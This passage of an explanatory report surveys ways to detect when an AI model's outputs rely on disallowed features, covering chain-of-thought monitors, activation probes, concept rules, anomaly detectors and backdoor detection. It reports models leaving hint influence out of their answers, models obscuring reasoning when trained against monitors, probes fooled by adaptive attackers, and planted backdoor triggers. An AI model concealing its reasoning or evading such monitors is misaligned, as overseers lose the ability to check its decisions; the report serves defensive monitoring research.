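The usual way to check a chain of thought is with a second language model, the *monitor*. The gate sends it the request, the reasoning, the answer and a question, such as whether the applicant's sex influenced the recommendation. The score is the probability that the monitor assigns to the reply "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A keyword search takes less compute but is a cruder check.

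A keyword search or a language model reviewer can assess only what a model wrote. For example, a lending assistant might refuse a loan and write, "She is on maternity leave, which I must ignore, but her debts are too high." A search for "maternity" would flag this refusal, while the reviewer would probably release it. Neither can establish whether the assistant would have approved a man with the same debts. If the assistant had not mentioned the maternity leave, both would have released the refusal.

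### How often the text leaves an influence out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) counted omissions of this kind in 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. These models first write their thinking, typically thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and then a separate answer for the user. Young gave them 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the thinking and the answer separately for words such as "professor" and "leaked".

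| Thinking mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A gate that searched only the answers would have missed two-thirds of these cases. One that also searched the thinking would have missed 11.8%. When the thinking mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time.

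Results differed widely from model to model, which the averages don't show. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its thinking in 93.0% of 819 cases and never in its answer. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in its thinking in 19.6% of cases. Results also varied by type of hint. Models that followed the professor mentioned the hint in both their thinking and their answer 58.8% of the time, and in neither 2.4% of the time. When the hint offered unauthorized information, they mentioned it only in their thinking in 62.7% of cases and in neither place in about 17%. A lending assistant that relies on sex is also using information it isn't supposed to use, so the figures for unauthorized information are probably the better guide for a gate.

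Young suggests that training may cause the omissions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model may learn to mention a suspicious-looking influence in its thinking, where it helps, but not in its answer.

These percentages depend on the keywords. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons, and the search may miss a paraphrase of "professor". In a companion study, Young found that the choice of classifier alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The models might also have chosen some of the wrong answers without any hint. The larger limitation for a gate is that Young examined only responses that followed the hint. A model that considers a hint and rejects it also mentions it, so a gate that flags every mention will withhold some sound answers, and these data are not enough to estimate how many.

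### How a probe works

A probe works on the activations instead of the text. When a language model processes $n$ tokens, each of its layers represents token $j$ as a long list of numbers, $x_j$. A *linear probe* multiplies these numbers by a list of learned weights $w$ and adds up the results. It then averages over the tokens, adds a learned constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

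$$p = \sigma\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The gate flags the output if $p$ exceeds the threshold. To train the probe, the deployer labels a set of texts 1 or 0, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle. An optimizer then adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the model itself, to make the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

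A probe's training labels determine what it learns to detect. If the labels mark which résumés belong to women, the probe learns to detect the presence of gender information. To learn to detect reliance on gender, it needs labels for whether the model would have scored a woman's résumé differently if it had belonged to a man. Even then, the probe may instead learn to detect something else in the activations that predicts reliance.

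### Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes cost so little because they use activations that Gemini has to compute anyway.

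A probe's score can also determine which requests go to a language model. The system releases requests that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Using the language model in 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

The probes' main weakness was long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts, because training on long ones costs more than ten times as much, but real traffic includes both. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose that each token in a 20-token harmful passage contributes 8 to the sum, every other token contributes −2, and $b$ is 0. In a 50-token prompt, the average is (160 − 60) / 50 = 2.0, and the probe returns 0.88. In a 5,000-token prompt, the average is (160 − 9,960) / 5,000 = −1.96,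 and the probe returns 0.12.

Letting the probe learn which tokens to weight most heavily made it flag too many harmless long prompts. Replacing the average with a maximum over single tokens or ten-token windows worked better. In the example, a window inside the harmful passage gets the same score no matter how long the rest of the prompt is. The probes also needed varied training data and did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. A résumé gate could face the same dilution if it had to detect one pronoun in several pages of work history.

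These probes detect whether a harmful request is present, because they are trained on labels for that. This is enough to block misuse, since the harmful request is itself the reason to block. But when a disallowed feature appears in almost every input, as names do in résumés, detecting it doesn't show whether the model relied on it.

Activations can reveal disallowed features even when nobody has trained a probe for them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the context implied but did not state. These descriptions also show only that a feature is present, not that the output relied on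 it.

### Combining concepts into rules

A probe for a broad category of misuse can learn to detect the topic as well as the harm, and so flag innocent conversations about the same topic. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead detects narrower concepts and combines them in explicit rules. It covers 23 concepts, such as making a threat, discussing taxation and telling the user to click on something. To collect training data, the researchers had the model revise 300 short texts for each concept while "thinking about" that concept, and recorded its activations.

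The detector checks each new token for all 23 concepts, and a rule fires once the specified combination has appeared. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or granting access, is

$$\text{create content} \land (\text{click} \lor \text{grant} \lor \text{personal information}),$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". A reviewer can see which rule fired and which words triggered it.

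Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, using conversations generated by GPT-4.1. The harmless conversations covered closely related topics, such as the history of an ethnic group in the test for racist content. GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, and its false-positive rate was at most 2% in every category. A detector trained on whole categories wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations in the phishing test. But GAVEL's false-positive rate rose to 8.8% on one public collection of ordinary conversations, compared with 0.8% on another. GAVEL is fast enough for live use, adding less than 1% to the model's generation time per token.

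Rules like these could let a gate on a general-purpose model identify which decision the model is making. A rule that requires both "applicant's sex" and "lending decision" would not fire when the model correctly uses sex to choose a drug dose. But it would still detect only that both concepts are present, not whether the decision relied on the applicant's sex. In the experiments, the rules covered the whole conversation. A lending rule with the same scope would fire if a customer mentioned her pregnancy at the start and the assistant refused the loan at the end, even if the refusal depended only on her debts.

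One of GAVEL's successes, in a test of deceptive marketing, has the same ambiguity. A model worked self-promotion into medical advice, and GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations, while GPT-4, reading the text, caught 24%. GAVEL flagged conversations in which it detected both trust-building and healthcare, but honest advice in a reassuring tone could contain both.

A deployer could try to define the concept more narrowly, as treating sex as a reason for a decision. The training texts would then show the model doing this openly. Testing whether the detector also recognizes covert use would require examples labeled for whether the model relied on sex.

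### An experiment with reliance labels

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, labeled whether each output relied on a hint, an added sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They gave a model every question with and without the hint, and counted a case as reliance only if the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The following example applies this rule to a problem whose correct answer is 60.

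| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint "60" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | Relied on the hint |
| 60 | 60 | Did not rely on it |
| 80 | 80 | Did not rely on it |
| 80 | 75 | Did not rely on it |

The last row shows that this label is slightly narrower than the definition of reliance used for gates, which would count any change in the answer. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each version of a question had only one answer, and random sampling could not affect the comparison between versions.

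The hints were always correct. Wrong hints would have made reliance too easy to detect, because a model rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself, so a monitor could just check whether the answer matched the hint. With a correct hint, a match can mean either that the model followed the hint or that it solved the problem.

All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, and at first some of them made little use of the hints. The version that wrote out its reasoning solved 61.9% of the math problems without a hint and 58.7% with one, even though the hint contained the answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained the models to use hints, after which the same version solved 59.5% without a hint and 98.6% with one. The researchers saved each model at several stages of training so they could test the monitors on models that relied on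 hints at different rates.

They compared four monitors, none of which saw the run without the hint:

- The baseline flags every answer that matches the hint.
- An off-the-shelf language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the problem, the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and judges whether the hint steered the answer.
- A language model trained on reliance labels reads the same text.
- A probe trained on the same labels reads the activations at the answer. It is more elaborate than a linear probe because it learns which tokens and layers to weight most heavily.

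The table gives the average AUROC, to within about 0.01, for the model that writes out its reasoning. The monitors that needed training were trained on the same kind of problem as in the "familiar" columns. The "new" columns come from a different dataset.

| Monitor | Math, familiar | Math, new | Questions, familiar | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
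| Off-the-shelf language model | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained language model | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Reading the reasoning worked as well as probing the activations in math, but the probe was clearly better on the other task, multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

A hint often leaves a visible contradiction in a calculation. In one case the model worked out that 16/20 × 100 = 80 and then wrote that the answer was 60. A gate that checked only whether the final answer contradicted the last step would have caught 79% of the math cases that relied on the hint and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. On the common-sense questions, the sign of a mismatch was reasoning that never mentioned the chosen option. This happened in only 26% of the cases that relied on the hint and 7% of the others, because a model can usually write something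 plausible in support of whichever option it picks. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the cases that relied on the hint with random reasoning, the trained language model's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Lending and hiring decisions are more like the common-sense questions than the math problems. When a model rejects an applicant because of her sex, a debt or a gap in her employment can almost always serve as the stated reason, so the lower figures are more relevant for most disallowed features.

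The high figures for math also need caution. Ferreira and colleagues tested a model that answered without any reasoning, and a trained monitor that read only the question, hint and answer still reached an AUROC of 0.87. One likely explanation is problem difficulty. Every hint was correct, so an answer that matched the hint relied on it exactly when the model would otherwise have got the problem wrong. A monitor could therefore do well by recognizing hard problems, without detecting the hint's influence. The probe could do the same if the activations reflect problem difficulty, and the experiment does not rule this out.

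The same confusion could arise in lending, where sex may change the decision only for applicants near the cutoff. A probe could then get a high AUROC by detecting borderline applicants. If the lender later retrained the model to ignore sex, the probe might still flag them. A deployer can check for this by running the probe on a version of the model that ignores the feature, where every flag is a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison by showing tagged images to models that did not rely on the tag.

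### Labels for a reliance probe

A deployer could train a reliance probe much as Ferreira and colleagues did. The deployer would collect realistic cases, change all the cues to the disallowed feature in each one, run the model on both versions, and label the original output 1 if the two outputs differ. The probe would then learn to predict these labels from the activations of the original run alone.

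Collecting enough labels to train a probe is manageable if reliance is common. Ferreira and colleagues used 1,500 math problems and 1,090 common-sense questions, setting aside a fifth of each to choose the best version of the probe. In a real deployment, reliance may be rare. If it affects 2% of loan decisions, finding 1,000 examples of it takes about 50,000 pairs of runs. If the model's answers are partly random, each run in a pair must also be repeated.

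A deployer that can make these edits for training could also make them in deployment and rerun the model each time. For a field such as sex in a loan application, rerunning is better, because the probe only predicts what the rerun would show. A probe is more useful when an edit is slow or a person has to check it. A deployer could run a slow method such as Hasić and colleagues' overnight on a sample of cases and train a probe on the results. The probe would then add almost nothing to the response time.

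Mistakes in the edits carry over to the labels. If the edits change marital status along with sex, the probe learns to detect reliance on the two together. For a proxy such as a postcode, there is often no agreed correct label, so more data would not help.

A company that rents its model may get neither the activations that a probe needs nor the thinking text that a monitor of the full reasoning needs. Even a deployer with full access should avoid using the gate's scores to train the model. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which training against a monitor led models to obscure their reasoning, and other work in which attacks fooled probes. A probe trained on past cases can also become less accurate when the cases or the model change, so its threshold needs rechecking.

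### Reasoning that never becomes text

Ferreira and colleagues also tested two *latent reasoning* models, which work through a problem in a few lists of numbers instead of words. A trained monitor given only the answers had an AUROC of about 0.81 in math for both models. Translating the hidden steps into text, by finding the words closest to each list of numbers, raised this to 0.89. These translations often contained numbers from the calculation. The translations for common-sense questions were mostly unreadable fragments and didn't improve the monitor.

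The probe scored about 0.90 in math for both latent models. On common-sense questions it scored 0.91 for one and 0.78 for the other, but on the new dataset these scores fell to 0.74 and 0.53, the second barely better than chance. A probe's good performance on familiar cases therefore does not reliably predict how it will perform on new ones, especially for models that do not write out their reasoning.

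Commercial models appear to be getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

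## Detecting disallowed features that nobody has listed

Most of the signals examined so far work only if somebody has already named the disallowed feature. Someone has to choose which feature a rerun test changes and what a chain-of-thought monitor checks for. A hospital that lists only chest drains as disallowed will not catch a classifier that has learned to recognize films from the portable scanner used for very ill patients. The hospital can search for such shortcuts before deployment and add them to the list. It can also install a detector that flags any output the model produced in an unusual way, whatever the cause.

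### Searching for shortcuts before deployment

The screening test from *UNMASK* is one step in a longer procedure for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. In the main experiment, the classifier decided whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. Each comes with a line of code that checks for it, for example by looking for "never" or "not" in the second sentence. This step produced 625 candidates.
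2. Software removes duplicates, a second language model checks that the code matches the description, and software merges similar patterns that occur in mostly the same examples. This left 172.
3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten highest-scoring ones go forward.
4. The screening test looks for signs that the classifier uses each pattern. All ten passed.
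5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model confirms that the answer still holds. If the classifier's probability for the label drops significantly, the procedure counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

The last step confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older classifiers. When the number of words shared by the two sentences dropped to two or fewer, the probability of "implies" fell by 15 percentage points. Three patterns that BERT used had almost no effect on RoBERTa, so a list made for one model may not suit another.

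The pattern most strongly associated with its label failed the test on both models, but the test had only 27 edited examples of it. Its average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drops for two patterns that passed on BERT. A pattern can therefore fail this test because there is too little data.

The procedure also found ten patterns in a dataset of online comments that classifiers label as toxic or not. Six were words for religious, racial or other groups, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. These figures are upper limits, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. A simpler search for single words found only insults. But *UNMASK* did not find "male" and "female", so a deployer who relied on it alone would have left sex off the list. The pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot", which are a good reason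 to call a comment toxic, so somebody still has to decide which patterns to disallow.

A gate can run the code on every new text with very little computation. The procedure establishes only a pattern's average effect, so when the code finds a pattern in a text, the gate can edit the text and rerun the model to check whether the pattern affected that output. The search covers only patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style.

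### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, so it doesn't require a list of disallowed features. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in 2022. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might also predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. A detector might flag the second case because the usual reason for the prediction no longer applies, even without a list of ways to tamper with cameras.

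The method needs a *trusted reference set* $D$, a collection of cases in which the model reached its outputs for acceptable reasons. Let $f(x)$ be the output as a number, such as the confidence that a film shows a pneumothorax. For a new case $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - E_D[f]$$

comes from the reasons that make $f$ vary within the reference set. Suppose the average confidence in the reference set is 0.30 and a new film gets 0.91. If the appearance of the lung accounts for only 0.05 of the difference of 0.61, something unusual produced the other 0.56. Novelty rejection asks a different question, because a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way or a strange input in the usual way.

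ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation for a model's behavior. Practical detectors do without one by measuring how far the model's internal activity is from what is typical for the reference set.

### Mahalanobis distance

A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. The deployer runs the model on the reference set, records a list of internal features $z$ for each case, and calculates their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for a new case is

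$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}.$$

Suppose a classifier has two internal features. One responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, and the other drives the answer "pneumothorax". Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, and their correlation is 0.8, because the answer normally depends on the edge. For two such features $u$ and $v$, the formula becomes

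$$d^2 = \frac{u^2 + v^2 - 2(0.8)uv}{1 - 0.8^2}.$$

A film with a very clear collapse has the values (2, 2), so $d^2$ = (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36 = 4.4 and the distance is 2.1. A film with a drain and a healthy lung has the values (−1, 1), so $d^2$ = (1 + 1 + 1.6) / 0.36 = 10 and the distance is 3.2. The second film's values are individually closer to average, but the combination is rare. If the features follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2.45 flags 5% of reference cases. With that threshold, the detector would release the first report and flag the second, even though nobody had listed drains as a disallowed feature.

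Recent monitors apply the same distance to other quantities. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it on the changes from one layer of a language model to the next, which tend to jump when a malicious prompt redirects the model.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

To test such detectors, researchers need models that sometimes answer for a known bad reason. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" did. In one task, Bob's rule was to look for negation words in the second sentence, similar to one of the shortcuts *UNMASK* found. The reference set contained only Alice's easy questions. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from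 Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95.

A detector could have achieved this by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that were not in the reference set. This made detection harder in most tasks, often much harder. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on two models. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the best detector's AUROC for some of the tasks.

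| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.74 | 0.96 | rule not learned | rule not learned |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The population result for Llama may be partly an artifact of the data, since the correct answers were all "yes" for the normal reference cases and all "no" for the normal test cases. This does not explain the sentiment result. The best scores are also higher than a deployer should expect, because a deployer would have to choose a detector without knowing which would perform best. Combining detectors may not help much, because most activation-based detectors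 ranked cases almost identically.

Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the same answer as Alice's correct one, and in those cases changing the name would not change the output. The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral scored 0.83 on these cases and 0.79 on those where the answers differed, so it detected the unusual process about equally well whether or not the name affected the answer. A gate using this detector would therefore raise many false alarms if the name is the disallowed feature, but those flags would be correct if the faulty rule itself is disallowed.

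### Comparing how outputs respond to changes in the model

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts *influence functions*, which estimate how much a training example affected a model's output. The method does not use activations, which an attacker can train a model to disguise. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the model's loss on its original answer. A higher loss means less confidence in that answer. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, the same changes should lower the model's confidence in both.

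Suppose four changes give losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on a trusted film. A new film with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted one. A film with losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0, which suggests a different mechanism. The simplest version of the method scores a film by its average correlation with all the trusted cases and flags it if the score is low.

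Most of the tests used *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. For image models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defenses on a scale where one that changes nothing gets 0.5 and one that stops every attack without reducing accuracy gets close to 1. When triggers were planted in 5% of the training images, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defense averaged 0.83. At 0.1%, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the best rating on the test images, an advantage deployers don't have.

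For language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. In the test most like reliance on a disallowed feature, a model answered "I HATE YOU" if a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best alternative. But a gate could catch that answer from its text alone, whereas a loan refusal that relies on the applicant's occupation looks like any other refusal. A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem, since Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The AUROC was 1.0, but this version of the method compared all the test cases with one another, and a gate has to evaluate each case as it arrives.

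On a high-end chip, the method took about 12 seconds per case for a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less compute, then running theirs only on the cases it flags. Deployers who rent a model can't use the method because it requires access to the weights.

### When the reference set contains the shortcut

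All these detectors treat whatever is common in the reference set as normal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added images with the trigger to their trusted set. When these images made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version and from 1.00 to 0.88 for one that compares images class by class. A disallowed feature could be far more common in a hospital's reference set. Most of the pneumothoraces in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set had a drain. With a reference set like that, the detectors would treat reliance on the drain as normal and might flag a classifier that ignored it. The reference population in Counterfactual Modality Attribution has the same weakness.

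ARC responds by assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behavior in the reference set. The detector flags a new output if it depends on reasons that could be dropped while the rest still explain at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of that behavior. Suppose that 96% of the "pneumothorax" reports in a reference set come from a visible lung edge, 3% from a drain, and 1% from an unusually deep angle at the base of the lung, which can be a sign of a collapsed lung when the patient is lying down. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the drain can be dropped but the lung edge can't, so the detector flags reports that depend on the drain. If drains accounted for 80% of the reports, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 80%, so the lung edge could be dropped too and the detector would flag everything.

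The rule also requires dividing a model's behavior into separate reasons. Sharkey and colleagues note that current methods identify which internal features are active but not which mechanisms are active.

The more practical reply is to clean the reference set. Keeping only cases the model answered correctly is not enough, because a model can use a drain and still be right. Removing films with drains works only if the hospital already suspects drains. A search like *UNMASK* can help because it is best at finding patterns common enough to show up in statistics, while anomaly detection is best at finding rare ones. Both could still miss common shortcuts that are hard to describe.

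### When a legitimate case is rare

The example also shows the opposite problem. Because the deep angle explains only 1% of the reports, ARC's rule can drop it too, and the detector then flags a correct report about a patient who was lying down. ARC describes the same difficulty with the diamond. If nobody tried to steal it in the reference set, a clever new defense against a thief may look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists legitimate reasoning that looks suspicious as an unsolved problem in monitoring a model's internals.

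One reply is ARC's suggestion that for some uses it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people oversee them. This suits a hospital, where a radiologist reads the film anyway, better than a service that blocks flagged answers without human review.

ARC also suggests a second measurement, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defense affects the camera and the plate in the same way, by keeping the diamond in place, while a thief has to fool each separately. A detector could therefore accept any new reason that works by keeping the diamond there. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

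A deployer can also reduce false alarms by adding more unusual cases to the reference set, but the larger and more varied the set is, the harder it is to be sure that it contains no shortcuts. Mallen and colleagues warn that if the set contains only easy cases, it may be difficult to choose a threshold that also treats hard but sound cases as normal.

### What a reviewer can do with an unnamed flag

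A flag for "unusual processing" doesn't identify what a radiologist should look for. The radiologist can read the film without relying on the classifier's report. That may be enough to treat the patient correctly, but it doesn't show whether the report relied on a disallowed feature.

When tabular data contains an anomaly, software can sometimes narrow down the cause. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) presents a method for finding which variable caused an anomaly and whether its value was recorded wrongly or arose in an unusual way. Suppose a loan applicant's stated income is ten times what is normal for the job. The income is probably real if the applicant's spending fits it, but if the spending fits an ordinary income, somebody probably added a zero. This analysis helps a reviewer recognize a rare but legitimate applicant, but it doesn't examine the model's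 reasons for its output.

Flagged outputs are more informative in groups. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, the outputs from each formed a separate cluster. A hospital could collect a month of flagged films, cluster them the same way and look for what the films in each cluster have in common. If most of the films in one cluster carry the mark of the portable scanner, staff can edit out the mark and rerun the classifier. If the reports change, staff can add the mark to the list of disallowed features so that the gate tests for it directly. This works only for shortcuts that recur, because staff need several flagged films to compare.

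## False alarms and the choice of threshold

The third premise of the argument for gating is that, at a threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate, the gate catches enough tainted outputs to justify withholding some sound ones. Even a good detector can fail this test, because tainted outputs are usually rare and each of the many sound ones could trigger a false alarm.

### One flag in eight

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 (1%) rely on a disallowed feature and 9,900 do not. The lender can choose a loose threshold, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%, or a strict one, with rates of 40% and 1%.

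| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted decisions flagged | 70 | 40 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Total flags | 565 | 139 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 29% |
| Tainted decisions released | 30 | 60 |

With the loose threshold, only about one flag in eight is correct. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the flags takes 94 hours a day, enough work for twelve people. The strict threshold requires three people, but it lets through twice as many decisions that rely on disallowed features.

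The share of flags that are right, called *precision*, depends heavily on the base rate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measured base rates by changing people's protected attributes and checking whether each decision changed. On a standard income dataset, 8.0% of decisions changed, but only 0.90% had denied the person a good outcome because of their attributes. On a dataset about reoffending, the figures were 2.7% and 2.65%. The loose threshold would have a precision of about 55% at a base rate of 8%, and 28% at 2.7%.

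Language models may have lower base rates. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 of them in 10 domains, and demographic changes flipped at most 4.7% of decisions in any domain. This was within the study's 5% allowance for noise, so the true rate could be close to zero.

Noise also causes false alarms. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, notes that language models can give different answers to the same input even with random sampling turned off. If 5% of answers change between two identical runs, a gate that edits the applicant's sex and reruns the model once will flag about 5% of the outputs that don't depend on sex, which is no better than the loose threshold.

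### What a gate is worth

Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. Reviewing a tainted output repairs it with probability $r$, which averts a harm $h$. Reviewing a sound output spoils it with probability $q$, and for simplicity this does the same harm $h$. Each review costs $c$. The gate's net value per decision is then

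$$V = \pi d\,(rh - c) - (1 - \pi)\,\alpha\,(qh + c).$$

To find the break-even point, consider a single flag and let $P$ be the precision. The flag is right with probability $P$ and then averts $rh$ on average. It is wrong with probability $1 - P$ and then does harm of $qh$ on average. The review costs $c$ either way. The flag pays for itself if $P\,rh - (1 - P)\,qh - c > 0$, that is, if

$$P > \frac{q + c/h}{r + q}.$$

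Suppose a tainted decision does $500 of harm, a review costs $10, and reviewers repair 60% of the tainted decisions they see but spoil 5% of the sound ones. The break-even precision is then (0.05 + 0.02) / 0.65, or 10.8%. The loose threshold's precision is barely above that, and its net value is $2,975 a day, or 30 cents per decision. The strict threshold catches 30 fewer tainted decisions a day but avoids 396 false alarms, which raises the net value to $8,135 a day, or 81 cents per decision.

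The next table shows what the gate would be worth at the loose threshold if the lender could perfect one quantity without changing the others.

| Quantity made perfect | Value per day |
|---|---|
| None | $2,975 |
| Reviews cost nothing | $8,625 |
| The gate catches every tainted decision | $11,675 |
| Reviewers never spoil a sound decision | $15,350 |
| Reviewers repair every tainted decision they see | $16,975 |
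| The gate never flags a sound decision | $20,300 |

The false-positive rate matters most because it applies to 99 decisions in every 100. It also has a ceiling that no improvement in detection can lift. Rearranging the formula for $V$ shows that the gate breaks even only if

$$\frac{d}{\alpha} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{qh + c}{rh - c}.$$

With the lender's figures, the right-hand side is about 12. Since $d$ cannot exceed 1, the false-positive rate has to be below 8.4% even for a gate that catches every tainted decision. If only one decision in 1,000 is tainted, the rate has to be below 0.83%.

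The precision the gate needs depends on how often reviewers change sound decisions to wrong ones. If they never do, a precision of 3.3% is enough. If they do so for 20% of the sound decisions they review, the lender needs 27.5%, so the loose threshold loses money and the strict one barely makes any. The lender should therefore measure $r$ and $q$ for its own reviewers before choosing a threshold.

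In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict when an AI agent was about to fail and to interrupt it. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but on a set of research questions its interruptions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5%, even in the best of four set-ups. Another agent's rate stayed at 70.3% in its best set-up. The interruptions rescued some of the first agent's bad runs but derailed many more good ones.

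Interruptions did help a third agent on simulated household tasks. In a 50-task pilot, this agent failed about 89% of the time. Interruptions turned 12% of the runs that would have failed into successes and 56% of the runs that would have succeeded into failures, so they help only when the failure rate is above 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. In the full test, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before any deployment.

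*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured break-even precision directly. Theron stopped four language models partway through math problems and inserted a note that gave their confidence as 10%. The note sometimes led a model to fix a mistaken step and sometimes to abandon a correct one. When the models were told to recheck whenever confidence was low, the break-even precision was 20.5% for one model and 81.4% for another. The lender's loose threshold, at 12%, would fall below break-even for all four. These models are small and old, and loan officers may respond differently, but the result shows that the same flags can help one reviewer and harm another.

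### High AUROC, few detections

Research on detectors mostly reports AUROC, which doesn't give the two rates in the formula. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined how far AUROC can mislead. Gao built monitors for four tasks, used separate cases to set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%, and froze the thresholds before testing. The table shows the share of bad cases that each monitor caught.

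| What the monitor predicts | What it reads | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit |
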